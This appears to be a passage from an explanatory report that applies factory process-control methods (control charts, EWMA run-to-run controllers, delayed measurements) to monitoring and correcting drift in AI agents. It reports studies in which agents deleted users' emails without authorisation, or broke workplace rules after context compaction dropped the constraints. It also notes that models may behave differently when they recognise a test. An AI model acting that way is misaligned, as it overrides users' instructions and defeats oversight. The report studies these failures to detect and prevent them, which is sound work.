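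That takes 24 days at 50 tasks a day. Detecting a two-point fall would take about 96 days. These figures assume that the operator knows the original 58% exactly. If it is an estimate, detecting the four-point fall takes about 2,400 tasks before the change and 2,400 after it.

A company that gives the agent 200 jobs a day would expose 4,800 jobs in 24 days. If the agent's success rate on those jobs also fell by four percentage points, about 192 of them would fail because of the change. The company would have to work out which ones, and the test score would not help.

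Faster detection is expensive. In a Hacker News discussion, someone who appears to be the tracker's maker put the cost of running 50 tasks at $100 to $150 a day at API prices and said the daily ranges were "not super useful at the moment". At that price, 1,200 tasks would cost $2,400 to $3,600. In a copy of the discussion on frontpage, a co-author of SWE-bench, a related benchmark, advises running 300 tasks five or ten times a day. That would produce at least 1,500 results a day, enough to detect a four-point fall within a day, but cost at least $3,000 daily.

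In the same discussion, a user reported that the tracker showed a statistically significant drop of about 4% over the previous month. With 1,500 results and a known baseline of 58%, a four-point drop would be about three standard deviations, and so unlikely to be chance. But the cause would still be unclear. According to MarginLab's description, which qwesr123 quotes in *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro*, the company always uses the latest Claude Code release, so a drop could come from the harness even if the model stayed the same.

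### Repeating the same tasks

The calculation above treats every task as an independent draw with a 58% chance of success. If a test repeats the same 50 tasks, its score may vary much less. Suppose the agent always passes 20 of them, always fails 12, and has an even chance on the other 18. Its average is still 58%, but only those 18 tasks make the score vary. The standard deviation falls to 4.2 points and the 95% range to about ±8.3 points.

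An operator can use this by comparing results task by task. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) recommends McNemar's test, which ignores every task whose result stayed the same. If the agent hasn't changed, a task should be as likely to go from fail to pass as from pass to fail. Suppose five of 50 tasks go from pass to fail and none go the other way. The probability of this by chance is (½)^5, or about 3%, so a ten-point fall can be statistically significant. However, the result applies only to those 50 tasks, and the test would not detect an agent getting worse at other work.

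### Why a daily 5% test keeps raising alarms

A threshold that allows a 5% chance of error is reasonable for a single comparison. If an operator applies it every day to an agent that hasn't changed, it gives a false alarm about once every 20 days. With independent results, the chance of at least one false alarm in n days is

1 − 0.95^n,

which is 51% after two weeks, 79% after 30 days and 99% after 90. About half of these alarms would be for apparent improvements, so an operator who ignores those would still get a false alarm about every 40 days.

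Using a rolling average doesn't solve this. *Who Drifted* (2026) tested a rolling comparison at the 5% level, repeated at every new observation, on data with no drift. The comparison gave a false alarm in 75% of runs on one dataset and 67% on another. Some of its apparent successes were also false, because in runs that did contain a change, the alarm came before the change in 16 of 60 cases on one dataset and 10 of 60 on the other.

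One remedy is to use three-sigma limits, which would give a false alarm about once a year on a daily score. But with 50 tasks those limits are ±21 points, so the agent's score would have to fall from 58% to below 37% to raise an alarm. A CUSUM chart of daily scores would detect a four-point fall in about 29 days on average, compared with about 128 for the three-sigma limits, and would give fewer false alarms.

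*Who Drifted* recommends another method, the e-process, which works like a series of bets against the claim that nothing has changed. The bettor starts with one unit of money and stakes some of it on each new observation, at odds that would be fair if nothing had changed. If nothing has changed, the bettor has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units, so an alarm set at 20 units limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, however often the operator checks. In the tests, this method stayed within its false-alarm limit and detected every drift that was detectable with the reference observations it had. A conventional detector with properly calibrated limits also controlled false alarms, but missed a subtle change.

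Cheaper measurements also reduce exposure, because an operator can take them more often. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) requested one token at a time from 189 model services and recorded the probabilities each model assigned to possible tokens. Hourly checks over more than four months found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models whose weights are public. Two providers declined to share details about suspected changes, so the true number is uncertain. This method can reveal within hours or days that a provider has changed a model, but not whether the change made the model's work worse. It would also miss a fault in the harness or a tool.

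### Blank wafers and benchmark tasks

The test wafers fabs use to check their machines are often blank. Semiconductor Engineering's *Inspecting unpatterned wafers* describes how engineers run one through a machine and then count the particles on it. If they also count the particles beforehand, they know how many the machine added. A blank wafer costs far less than one that has been through hundreds of steps, and its smooth surface makes particles easy to count.

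But Iturralde notes in *Non-product patterned particle test wafer and testing method therefor*, a Sony patent, that contamination on blank wafers does not necessarily match contamination on product, possibly because particles interact differently with a patterned surface. Iturralde proposes a test wafer with the same surface pattern as the product but without the layers underneath, and expects it to give more realistic results at a fraction of the product's cost.

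Measuring actual product avoids the mismatch but can leave gaps in the sample. *Computation of Wafer-At-Risk from Theory to Real Life Demonstration* describes a gradual move from blank wafers to product measurements over a decade. Fabs that make many different products can't set up a measurement for each one, so most follow selected lots of their highest-volume products. Those lots may be delayed or may never pass through some of the machines.

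Benchmark tasks, like blank wafers, are easy to score but may be a poor guide to real work. METR, which evaluates AI models, suggests in its *Research Update* (2025) that models may be better at tasks a computer can score, partly because AI developers often train them on such tasks. It thinks this may help explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet did well on tasks that take people about an hour, while AI tools slowed software developers down in a trial of real projects.

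A benchmark can also contain faulty tasks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro tasks are broken, for example because their tests reject correct solutions or accept incomplete ones. MarginLab uses a selected subset, so its share of broken tasks may differ. If 30% of a benchmark's tasks gave the same result whatever the agent did, a four-point fall on the sound tasks would lower the overall score by only 2.8 points.

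Unlike wafers, recent models also show signs of recognising when they are being tested, so an agent may behave differently in a test than at work.

An operator can avoid some of these problems by reviewing a random sample of the agent's real jobs. A reviewer who checks 10 of the 200 jobs the agent does each day will soon see a fault that affects every job. If the fault affects 5% of jobs, the reviewer needs to check 20 on average to see it, by which time the agent has done about 400. If it affects 1%, the reviewer needs to check about 300 to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, which takes 30 days, or 6,000 jobs, assuming the reviewer recognises the fault.

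## Run-to-run control: correcting a process between batches

Run-to-run control makes small corrections to a recipe between runs, using measurements of earlier runs. A run can be a lot or a single wafer. If a fab instead waited for a control chart to detect a worn polishing pad, it would first make many lots with film that was too thick. According to Liu and colleagues, Sachs and co-workers proposed the method in the early 1990s, and fabs now depend on it.

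The run-to-run controller changes the machine's settings between runs. During a run, faster controllers inside the machine operate the valves and heaters to hold the temperature, pressure and gas flow at those settings.

### The standard controller

The usual model of a process with one setting is

y(n) = α + β × u(n) + noise.

Here y(n) is the measured result of run n, such as film thickness, and u(n) is the setting, such as polishing time. The gain, β, is how much the result changes when the setting changes by one unit. The offset, α, covers everything else that affects the result.

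Engineers estimate the gain from experiments and keep that estimate, b, fixed. After each run, the controller updates its estimate of the offset, a, with the same kind of weighted average as an EWMA chart:

a(n) = λ × [y(n) − b × u(n)] + (1 − λ) × a(n−1).

It then chooses the setting that should bring the next run to the target, T:

u(n+1) = [T − a(n)] / b.

The two steps amount to one simple rule. The controller chose u(n) so that b × u(n) = T − a(n−1). Substituting this into the first equation shows that the offset estimate changes by λ times the latest error, e(n) = y(n) − T. The setting therefore changes by

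u(n+1) − u(n) = −(λ/b) × e(n).

Suppose each extra second of polishing removes 25 angstroms, so b is −25. If the last lot came out 50 angstroms too thick and λ is 0.4, the controller adds 0.4 × 50/25, or 0.8 seconds.

### Why the error stops growing

Now suppose wear adds δ to the result at every run. The next error is the last error, plus the new drift, minus the effect of the correction:

e(n+1) = (1 − λβ/b) × e(n) + δ + change in noise.

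Without drift or noise, each error is the previous one multiplied by 1 − λβ/b. If λβ/b is 0.5, the error halves every run. If it is 1.5, the error also halves but changes sign each time, because the controller overshoots. Above 2, each overshoot is larger than the last. If b has the wrong sign, λβ/b is negative and every correction makes the error worse. The controller is therefore stable only if

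0 < λβ/b < 2.

*Stability and Sensitivity of an EWMA Controller* (Ingolfsson and Sachs, 1993) contains the original analysis. *Some properties of EWMA feedback quality adjustment schemes* (2001) reports that the same condition holds for many kinds of drift.

Under steady drift, the average error settles when e(n+1) equals e(n), which gives

e = δb / (λβ).

The controller bounds drift by keeping the average error from growing past a fixed size, even though the machine keeps wearing at the same rate. Without the controller, the error would grow with every run, reaching nδ after n runs. The bound holds only while the drift is steady, the gain stays within the stable range and the setting has not reached its limit.

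### Choosing the weight

A larger λ leaves less error from drift, but it also makes the controller respond more to noise that will not be there on the next run. If b equals β and the noise has variance σ², the variance of the error, V, satisfies

V = (1 − λ)² × V + 2λσ²,

so V = 2σ² / (2 − λ). The controller multiplies the noise variance by 2/(2 − λ).

For example, suppose a process drifts by 0.5 per run and its noise has a standard deviation of 2. The mean squared error is the square of the drift error plus the noise variance.

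| Weight λ | Drift error | Its square | Noise variance | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.5 | 6.25 | 4.44 | 10.7 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 5.33 | 6.3 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 8.00 | 8.3 |

The best weight here is about 0.52. Zhang, Deng and Baras (2001), in *Performance Evaluation of Run-to-Run Control Methods in Semiconductor Processes*, found the same pattern when they simulated a drifting polisher over about 30 runs. The root-mean-square error in the removal rate was 82 with a weight of 0.1, 37 with 0.5 and 59 with 0.9, compared with 179 without a controller.

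### Over-adjustment and Deming's funnel

If a process has noise but no drift, the best weight is zero. The quality expert W. Edwards Deming demonstrated this by dropping marbles through a funnel at a target. The marbles scatter even if the funnel stays still. According to the Deming Institute, he used the experiment to show how "tampering", his term for changing a process without first studying why it varies, makes the process worse.

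Quality America's *Tampering effects and diagnosis* lists the four rules Deming compared. One is to leave the funnel alone. Another is to move it after each drop by the full size of the error, in the opposite direction. This is the standard controller with λ = 1 and a correct gain, so it doubles the variance and makes the typical miss about 41% larger. A worse rule is to place the funnel over the spot where the last marble landed. Each error then becomes the starting point for the next, and the marbles wander further and further from the target.

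A developer who adds an instruction to an agent's prompt after every bad run may be tampering too. If the failure was a one-off, the next run would probably have gone well anyway, but the new instruction will affect every later run.

Deming's lesson applies only to a stable process. MacGregor (1990), in *A Different View of the Funnel Experiment*, replied that stable processes are uncommon in continuous process industries, where active control had produced excellent results for decades. In the example above, the mean squared error by the fifth run is larger with no control than with full correction.

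The best weight therefore depends on how much of each deviation will persist. *On the interaction between measurement strategy and control performance in semiconductor manufacturing* (Su, Yu and Ogunnaike, 2008) shows that when a process varies randomly with no steady drift, the best weight ranges from zero if none of each random change persists to one if all of it does.

It can take a lot of data to tell whether a process is shifting or just noisy. In *Design and Performance Analysis of the Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Mean Estimate*, Chen and Elsayed (2002) studied 175 film-thickness measurements from an uncontrolled furnace process at TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker. A stretch of 30 measurements showed no significant correlation between runs and looked like pure noise. The full set did show correlation, consistent with the process jumping to a new level about once every four runs.

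Chen and Elsayed calculated a best weight of about 0.225 and estimated that almost half the variance could potentially be removed. But their fitted model implies that a controller with this weight would reduce the variance by only about 7%, because the process would usually jump to a new level before the controller had adjusted to the previous one.

### When the gain is wrong

A small weight can keep the controller stable even when the gain is badly estimated. With λ = 0.2, the setting's true effect can be almost ten times the assumed effect, while with λ = 1 the limit is twice the assumed effect.

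In practice the margin can be smaller. Zhang, Deng and Baras repeated their simulation with a controller whose estimates of the process were all 20% too low. The typical error was 121 with a weight of 0.3 and 1,041 with a weight of 0.9, compared with 285 with no controller. Both weights meet the stability condition above, since λβ/b was only about 1.1 even at 0.9. But that condition covers a single setting without limits, and their controller chose four settings at once, each with its own limits.

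The gain can also drift. *EWMA Run-to-Run Controllers with Gain Updating* (Wang and He, 2008) proves that if the gain rises by a fixed amount every run, a controller that updates only the offset eventually becomes unstable, whatever weight it uses. If the gain falls, as when a worn pad removes less film per second, each correction does less than intended and the error from drift grows.

The remedy is to keep the offset fixed and update the gain:

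b(n) = λ × [y(n) − a] / u(n) + (1 − λ) × b(n−1).

This controller completely removes the error caused by a drifting gain, but it fails if the offset keeps drifting. Engineers therefore have to know whether the gain or the offset is drifting.

An agent's developer rarely has a reliable estimate of the gain. In SlopCodeBench, for example, instructions to avoid wasteful code reduced erosion much more in some models than in others, though the effects had the same sign. If an instruction backfires, a developer who keeps strengthening it will make the problem worse, and a smaller weight will only slow the worsening.

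### Removing the remaining error

The standard controller always lags behind a steady drift because it corrects only for errors that have already appeared. Butler and Stefani (1993), in *Application of Predictor Corrector Control to Polysilicon Gate Etching*, added a second weighted average that estimates the drift per run, so that the controller could correct for the next run's drift in advance. Fan and Chang (2010), in *Recursive Least Squares Run-to-Run Control with Time-Varying Metrology Delays*, describe a later version, which simplifies to

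D(n) = D(n−1) + λ₂ × e(n)

a(n) = a(n−1) + D(n−1) + λ₁ × e(n)

u(n+1) = [T − a(n) − D(n)] / b.

D is the estimated drift per run. As long as results average above target, D keeps rising and the corrections keep growing. D can therefore settle only when the average error is zero.

In the earlier example, weights of 0.36 and 0.04 give a mean squared error of 5.2, compared with 6.3 for the best standard controller. But if the drift stops, the extra average only adds noise. The error stays at 5.2, while a standard controller with a weight of 0.36 would have an error of 4.9.

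*Control and Monitoring of Semiconductor Manufacturing Processes* (Qin, Cherry and colleagues, 2004) reports that fabs used the double controller less than the standard one, because it is harder to tune and can add variability when noise is high. The gain in accuracy can also be small. In a simulated polishing process that Liu and colleagues describe, the mean squared error of Butler and Stefani's controller was only about 5% lower than that of the standard controller.

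### Late measurements

Measurements often arrive too late for the next run because the lot has to travel to a metrology tool and wait in a queue. If the controller keeps reacting to old errors, it may correct the same one repeatedly.

Suppose a process jumps 10 units above target, the controller uses full correction, and each result arrives one run late. The errors are then 10, 10, 0, −10, −10, 0, 10 and so on. The first correction brings the error to 0, but the controller then corrects again for the second error of 10, which occurred before the first correction took effect. The process keeps oscillating even though nothing else disturbs it.

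Su and colleagues calculated the stability limit for this kind of controller. If the latest available result is from d runs ago, the limit on λβ/b is

2 × sin( π / (2 × (2d − 1)) ).

The last column below is the error that a drift of 0.5 per run would cause if the controller operated exactly at that limit. A usable controller needs a lower weight and so leaves a larger error.

| Age of latest result (runs) | Limit on λβ/b | Drift error at the limit |
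|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 1.12 |
| 8 | 0.21 | 2.39 |

Measuring fewer runs has a similar effect. If the fab measures one lot in five and adjusts the recipe only then, five runs of drift build up between corrections, and the average error on the measured lots is five times as large.

The controller can avoid correcting the same error twice if it compares each late measurement with the recipe the fab used for that lot. *Stability analysis of semiconductor manufacturing process with EWMA run-to-run controllers* (2015) gives the equation that determines whether such a controller is stable. If the estimated gain b equals the true gain β, the delay drops out of the equation, so delay alone can't cause instability. The controller still lags behind the drift. With f extra runs of delay, the average error settles at δ × (1/λ + f), which is 4.5 for a drift δ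 of 0.5, a weight λ of 0.5 and seven extra runs. Good and Qin's *On the stability of MIMO EWMA run-to-run controllers with metrology delay* points out that delay can still make the process unstable if the estimated gain is wrong.

An agent's developer needs the same kind of record. Suppose the developer fixes a prompt on Tuesday and receives reviews of Monday's runs on Wednesday. If the reviews don't show which version of the prompt produced each run, the developer may fix the same problem again and overcorrect.

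The double controller also has to be set for the right data delay, because it projects the drift forward. Fan and Chang simulated a process that drifted by 3 per run, with results arriving one run late. The controller's average error was 0.9 when set for the correct delay, 3.7 when set for no delay, and −1.9 when set for a delay of two runs. Each run of error in the delay setting shifted the average error by roughly one run's drift.

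Extra metrology tools can be worth their cost for this reason. In an example from Su and colleagues, eight machines share one metrology tool, and each result arrives after eight runs. A second tool would halve the delay and reduce the variance by a calculated 39%. When lots have to queue for measurement, they recommend starting with the lot from the machine closest to its maximum allowable delay. If a machine reaches that limit, the fab should stop it until the measurement arrives.

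### Dead bands

Sometimes each adjustment creates extra work. Changing an agent's prompt, for example, may require a new round of tests and a new baseline for every control chart. Engineers can make fewer adjustments by using a dead band, a range around the target within which they leave the recipe alone. Liu and colleagues describe a controller that uses a control chart for this, so ordinary noise rarely changes the settings.

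A dead band still limits drift, but less tightly. Suppose the process drifts 0.5 units per run and the controller makes a full correction whenever the process mean reaches 3 units from target. Ignoring noise, it adjusts the recipe every six runs, and the average error is 1.75 units.

Basing a full correction on one noisy reading is risky. If an on-target process gives a reading three standard deviations too high, the correction moves the process three standard deviations too low. Engineers can avoid this by applying the dead band to a smoothed estimate of the error, or by making only part of the correction.

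The right width depends on costs. Su and colleagues cite work by Box and co-authors that balances the cost of adjusting and measuring against the cost of being off target. But they note that this work does not consider how sampling affects stability, so the schedule with the lowest calculated cost might not keep the process stable.

### Results on real machines

Some of the best-known results come from an etching machine at Texas Instruments whose output drifted as it aged. In *Supervisory run-to-run control of polysilicon gate etch using in situ ellipsometry* (1994), Butler and Stefani measured the film with an optical sensor inside the machine so they could calculate a new recipe for every wafer. In a 200-wafer experiment, their double controller reduced the standard deviation of the etch rate from its target by 36%, equivalent to a fall of about 59% in mean squared error.

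*Compensating for CMP Pad Wear Using Run by Run Feedback Control* (Smith, Boning and colleagues, 1996) tested a standard controller on a polisher. A pad normally lasted 100 to 200 wafers before the results became too uneven. The researchers polished 500 wafers on one pad, in lots of 10, and measured the last two of each lot. The controller then adjusted the pressure on the wafer, the pressure behind it, the table speed and the pad profile setting.

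The removal rate averaged 1,597 angstroms a minute against a target of 1,600, and varied by 2% from wafer to wafer. The rate showed no sign of wear even at the end. The experiment had no uncontrolled run, so Smith and colleagues used the controller's data to estimate how the polisher would have performed without the controller.

Both experiments took place under close supervision. *Advanced Process Control in Dielectric Chemical Mechanical Polishing (CMP)* (Fang, Smith and colleagues, 1999) describes a test closer to production conditions, which used patterned wafers and adjusted only the polishing time. Over more than 90 lots, the error in film thickness was about 120 angstroms. A new product was harder to control because engineers had to estimate its polishing time before they had any measurements. Similarly, a correction that suits an agent on one kind of task may be wrong for another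 kind.

Controllers can also manage several settings together. Liu and colleagues describe a furnace with five heating zones at STMicroelectronics. After each batch, the fab measures five test wafers, and the controller adjusts the deposition time and four of the temperatures. The controller allows for ageing by multiplying its predictions by the ratio of measured to predicted thickness. The films became more uniform and closer to the target.

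A fab's metrology mainly determines how often it can make corrections. In 2008, Su and colleagues reported that metrology tools built into the machine typically allowed a correction every 5 to 10 minutes, while separate tools allowed one every few hours to a day. Virtual metrology can shorten the wait, but they warned that noisy predictions may cancel the benefit. In a 2018 survey, Liu and colleagues still called the standard controller a natural starting point because it is simple and has worked well in many applications.

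### How a controller can hide a failing machine

The polisher's steady removal rate also shows the main danger of feedback, which is that it can hide wear in the equipment. The pad wore throughout the experiment, and the controller compensated mainly by changing the pressure on the wafer and the table speed. The wear was visible in these recipe changes but not in the product measurements, so an engineer who charted only the removal rate would have missed it.

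This can continue until the setting reaches its limit. To cancel a drift of δ per run, the controller has to change the setting by δ/β each run. If the drift is 0.5, the gain β is 1 and the setting can move by 20 units, it reaches its limit after 40 runs. The product then starts drifting at the full rate, although its chart may have looked normal until then.

Feedback can also hide a sudden shift. In a process without a controller, a Shewhart chart soon detects a three-sigma shift. A standard controller with a weight of 0.5 halves the shift in the product after every run, so if the chart misses it in the first few runs, the product soon looks normal again. The chart's limits also have to be wider, because the controller adds noise. As a result, the chart has only about a 40% chance of ever detecting the shift.

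The controller's offset estimate, by contrast, moves by the full three sigma and stays there. Noise in the estimate has a standard deviation of only 0.58σ, so the change is more than five standard deviations and easy to detect. Fabs therefore need to chart the adjustments as well as the product. When they expect wear, they can compare a pad's adjustments with those for earlier pads at the same age and investigate if they are unusually large.

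Charting the adjustments won't reveal every fault. Qin and colleagues note that run-to-run controllers can't compensate for drift in the metrology tool and instead transfer it to the product. Fang and colleagues found a constant difference of 47 angstroms between their polisher's built-in metrology tool and a separate one. If the built-in tool were wrong, the controller would have made every film 47 angstroms too thick or too thin while the tool's measurements showed the films on target. A fab needs a reference wafer or an independent measurement to find such an error. The same could happen to a developer who adjusts an agent according to scores from another language model, if the scoring model changes.

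An agent's harness can hide faults in a similar way by retrying failed tool calls. Suppose it tries each call up to three times and failures are independent. If the tool's failure rate rises from 2% to 20%, only 0.8% of calls fail all three attempts, so a chart of completed tasks may barely change. A chart of first attempts would show ten times as many failures. If the tool's failure rate then rises to 60%, about 22% of calls fail even with retries.

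## Correcting an agent while it works

A run-to-run controller needs a setting it can change by a chosen amount. An agent has no such setting for staying on task, but its operator can change what the model reads at the next step or what it starts from.

| Action | What it can correct | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reminder | Instructions that have lost their effect | Extra tokens, often for a short-lived effect |
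| Fresh context | A misleading history | Any useful information that nobody saved |
| Repaired summary or memory | Missing or false information that later steps rely on | Checking what to keep |
| Changed prompt | The same fault in every run | New tests and a new baseline |
| Restart | A run that is unlikely to succeed | The work done so far |

### Reminders and equilibrium

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue that drift in conversations settles at a stable level, which reminders can lower. They compared each model with a reference model, GPT-4.1, which had the user's original goal and the same conversation history. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

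D = Σ q(y) × ln[ q(y) / p(y) ],

where q(y) and p(y) are the probabilities that the tested model and the reference give to each possible next token y. If the tested model splits its probability 90:10 between two tokens and the reference splits it 50:50, D is 0.37. It is zero only if the two models agree exactly. A small model may follow the goal but word things differently, so a rise in D is better evidence of drift than a high level.

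In one task, models rewrote a passage over eight turns as exactly three bullet points in an academic tone. The user made increasingly strong requests that conflicted with these rules, such as asking for a personal anecdote. In the other task, models played customers of a shop or an airline. Divergence fluctuated in both tasks but did not keep growing.

In the customer task, restating the goal at turns 4 and 7 cut the average divergence of three open models by 6% to 12%. An AI judge's average score for their replies rose from about 2.8 to 3.4 out of 5.

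The researchers' model of drift is

D(t+1) = D(t) + g(D(t)) + noise − effect of any reminder,

where g can pull the divergence back when it gets high. To look for this pull, they fitted a line to the change from each turn to the next:

D(t+1) − D(t) = a + b × D(t) + noise.

If b is negative, divergence tends to fall when it is high. The estimated equilibrium is D = −a/b, where the expected change is zero.

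| Model | b, no reminders | Equilibrium | b, reminders | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | −0.96 | 1.8 | −1.25 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −1.05 | 14.8 | −1.01 | 15.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −1.43 | 20.4 | −2.44 | 17.6 |

Reminders lowered the smaller Llama model's equilibrium by 14%, but the larger one's rose by 6%. The figure of 17.6 is better read as roughly the average divergence with reminders. The divergence would never settle at that value, because a slope of −2.44 is past the point at which a factory controller becomes unstable.

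### What pure noise would look like

Dongre and colleagues interpret the negative slopes as a restoring force. They also report correlations stronger than −0.7 between divergence and its next change, but two of the six correlations in their results are weaker, at −0.32 and −0.54.

Noise alone can produce the same pattern. Suppose the divergence has a fixed mean and each turn adds an independent random deviation with variance σ². The next change is the new deviation minus the current one, so its variance is 2σ² and its covariance with the current level is −σ². Then

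slope = −σ² / σ² = −1

correlation = −σ² / (σ × √2σ) = −1/√2, or about −0.71.

The fitted line would explain half the variance in the changes. Without reminders, GPT-4.1 and Llama 70B had slopes of −0.96 and −1.05, and the line explained 49.4% of the variance for both. Readings may have fallen after high ones only because most readings are lower than a high one.

The result is only weak evidence against unlimited wandering, in which each turn adds to the previous deviation and nothing removes it. Such wandering would give a slope close to zero in a long series, but it gives an average fitted slope of about −0.6 in a series of seven changes. The series seems to have been that short, because the published correlations are all values that seven data points can give, and an eight-turn conversation has seven changes.

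If deviations are independent from turn to turn, a high reading doesn't help predict the next one, and reacting to it is over-adjustment of the kind Deming warned about. Reminders on a fixed schedule could still lower the average deviation. A better test for a restoring force would be to push a conversation off course and measure how fast it recovers without help. The experiments with inherited drift did something similar, and whether an agent recovered depended heavily on the model.

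### Matching the correction to the error

In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) used a method closer to a factory controller, giving each conversation a numeric target. Four models played students with ADHD describing their school day, in 1,200 conversations of 28 turns each. After every four turns, four AI judges rated 18 symptoms, giving a total score between 0 and 54. The first score was the target. Some conversations received corrections on a schedule, and others only when the score had moved about 4.3 points from the target.

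| Correction | Mean score, first to last | Cut in rate of decline |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 to 7.6 | – |
| Two-sentence reminder | about 27 to 11 | 22–27% |
| Full persona description | about 26 to 13 | 35–38% |
| Instructions for specific deviations | 26.6 to 18.9 | 87% |

A separate model generated the specific instructions by comparing each symptom's current rating with its target and listing which behaviours the student model should show more or less. These instructions worked far better than repeating a fixed text. Waiting for the score to cross the threshold before correcting was no better overall than correcting on a schedule, and it led to at least as many corrections. The measurements seem to have been more useful for choosing what to correct than for choosing when to correct it.

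The 87% figure may overstate the benefit, because the ratings that guided the instructions also measured the result. It also covers only the period after corrections could begin to work. Uncorrected students lost 20 points in total, about 8 before that period and about 12 during it (2.39 per rating over five ratings). Students given specific instructions lost about 6 points before it and fewer than 2 during it. Starting corrections earlier might therefore help more than improving them.

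Drift continued in every condition. One reason may be that the harness removed each correction after a single reply, whereas a recipe change stays in effect until somebody changes it again. Leins and colleagues also suggest that in task-based conversations like Dongre's, the other speaker's requests may keep bringing the goal back into the conversation.

Reminders can also work for reasons unrelated to their content. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied 57 real sessions, mostly coding. They copied each session at several points and asked each copy questions, such as what its favourite programming language was. A judge scored from 0 to 3 how closely the answers matched the model's usual assistant manner. The shift away from that manner appeared early and did not grow.

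On a sample of 10 sessions, a 78-token exchange that reminded the model it was an AI assistant and demonstrated a short answer raised the average score from 1.54 to 2.91. A placebo exchange about unit conversions raised it to 2.00. In a separate test of output formats, compliance was 90% with the reminder, 89% with the placebo, and 82% with neither. A study without a placebo could therefore attribute too much of the improvement to the reminder's wording. These tests measured manner and format, so they provide little evidence about whether reminders improve the code.

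Repeating every instruction also wastes tokens. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a harness that sends short reminders when they are relevant, for example when an agent tries to finish with tasks still open. The harness limits how many times it sends some reminders and then accepts the agent's decision, which prevents an endless loop.

### Summaries that lose the rules

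Compaction can remove the instruction that a reminder would refer to. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to suggest emails to delete but not to delete any until told to. In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction. Afterwards, the user sent a message such as "continue", and the agent deleted emails in 30 sessions. In 28 of those, the compaction summary had dropped the instruction to wait. When the user restated the instruction after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions.

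In wider tests, summaries kept only 17% of such constraints on average. Wang and colleagues therefore had a small model copy constraints from the user's messages into a separate list, which the harness added after each summary. On questions with two possible answers, this raised compliance from about 54%, close to guessing, to 93–96%. Building the list took at most 13 seconds per 100,000 tokens of context.

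In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) found a similar effect with workplace rules, such as a ban on emailing people outside the company. Seven models never broke the rules while they could see them, but broke them in 30% of tests after one compaction. In a test with repeated compaction, violations reached 78% after four rounds. Adding the exact rule back after each summary took about 47 tokens and reduced violations to zero, while agents still completed 99% of permitted actions.

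Moving the rules to the system prompt also worked. When Chen put them in a user message, compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points, but it caused no extra violations when the same rules were in the system prompt, which the harness did not summarise. This fix suits permanent rules, but a user may add a new constraint halfway through a run.

Chen deliberately made the summaries very short, so the effect may be smaller in ordinary work. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) examined constraints in coding sessions from the SWE-chat dataset. Of the constraints that came up again after compaction, agents broke 29% of those the summary had dropped (7 of 24) and 19% of those it had kept (26 of 137). This difference could easily be due to chance. Most of Claude Opus 4.6's violations came before the first compaction, so compaction could not have caused them.

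Many sessions also end before they need compaction. *TraceLab* (2026) found compaction in only 9.7% of coding sessions, though those sessions averaged 3.7 compactions each. Agents that work for days will usually need it. For them, a list of rules is a small burden compared with an unauthorised deletion.

The harness could also check each summary against the list, as a fab measures a wafer after a risky step. Of the coding agents whose source code *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) surveyed, only Gemini CLI checked its own summaries.

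### When corrections add errors

Some agents write lessons from earlier attempts into a memory and read them before later ones. If a lesson is wrong, the correction itself becomes a source of drift. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Bilevel Coordinated Reflection*, analysed an agent that stores every lesson without checking it. Let V be how far the agent's performance falls short of the best possible, on a scale from 0 to 1. They assume that each update removes at least a share γ of the error on average and adds at most ν of new error:

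average V(t+1) ≤ (1 − γ) × V(t) + ν.

If V stays the same from one update to the next, the two effects balance at ν/γ. For example, if updates remove 10% of the error and add 0.02, the average error settles no higher than 0.2. A lower limit requires another assumption, that bad lessons keep adding some minimum amount of error and no update removes more than a certain share. If the upper and lower rates are the same, the average error converges to exactly ν/γ.

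The factory controller's remaining error, δb/(λβ), has the same form. It is the new error per run divided by the share that each correction removes. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) also derives this form for agents, with average drift equal to the drift rate divided by the recovery rate. But it assumes that the recovery rate is constant, so the formula is not evidence that real agents recover at a constant rate.

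In the factory, a polishing pad wears whether or not the controller acts, so correcting twice as often roughly halves the error. In the memory analysis, however, new error comes from the unchecked updates themselves, so updating twice as often would reach the same error floor sooner without lowering it.

The correction rate is also harder to control. An engineer chooses λ and measures how far each lot is above or below target. An agent that stores unchecked lessons has no such measurement, and γ depends on how good those lessons are. A developer could estimate γ from successive errors, but here too independent noise would be misleading, because it would make γ look close to 1 even if the lessons did nothing.

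Chen and colleagues' remedy is to keep a lesson only if an outside check, such as running the code, shows that it reduces the error. They prove that no judge that sees only the agent's text can improve results in every environment. A lesson that prices are in dollars is right for one database and wrong for another, and the text alone may not show which one the agent is using. Their experiments support the idea:

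| Lessons stored | Harmful ones accepted | Helpful ones accepted | Final error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.65 |
| All | 100% | 100% | 0.42 |
| Those a text-only judge accepts | 35% | 73% | 0.28 |
| Those an outside check accepts | 6% | 85% | 0.14 |

A team of agents with checked memory solved 72.2% of 500 software repair tasks, compared with 58.4% for a team with unchecked memory. In a published result, a single agent using the same model and no shared memory solved 70.8%, so unchecked shared memory may be worse than none. The checked system seems to have used the benchmark's scoring tests, and such tests are rarely available in ordinary work.

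Even a correct lesson can become outdated. In an allocation game where the best choice changed halfway through, agents that rechecked their stored lessons under the new conditions switched after 2.5 rounds on average, while agents that kept their old assessment took 7.8.

### Fresh contexts and restarts

When the history is causing the drift, the harness can give the model a fresh context and keep only the files and a few notes. The best argument for this is that models that stayed on goal when they started fresh often drifted when they were given the history of a model that had drifted. Compaction is a poor substitute, since Ding and colleagues found that the shift in manner changed by an average of only 0.03 points across 169 compactions.

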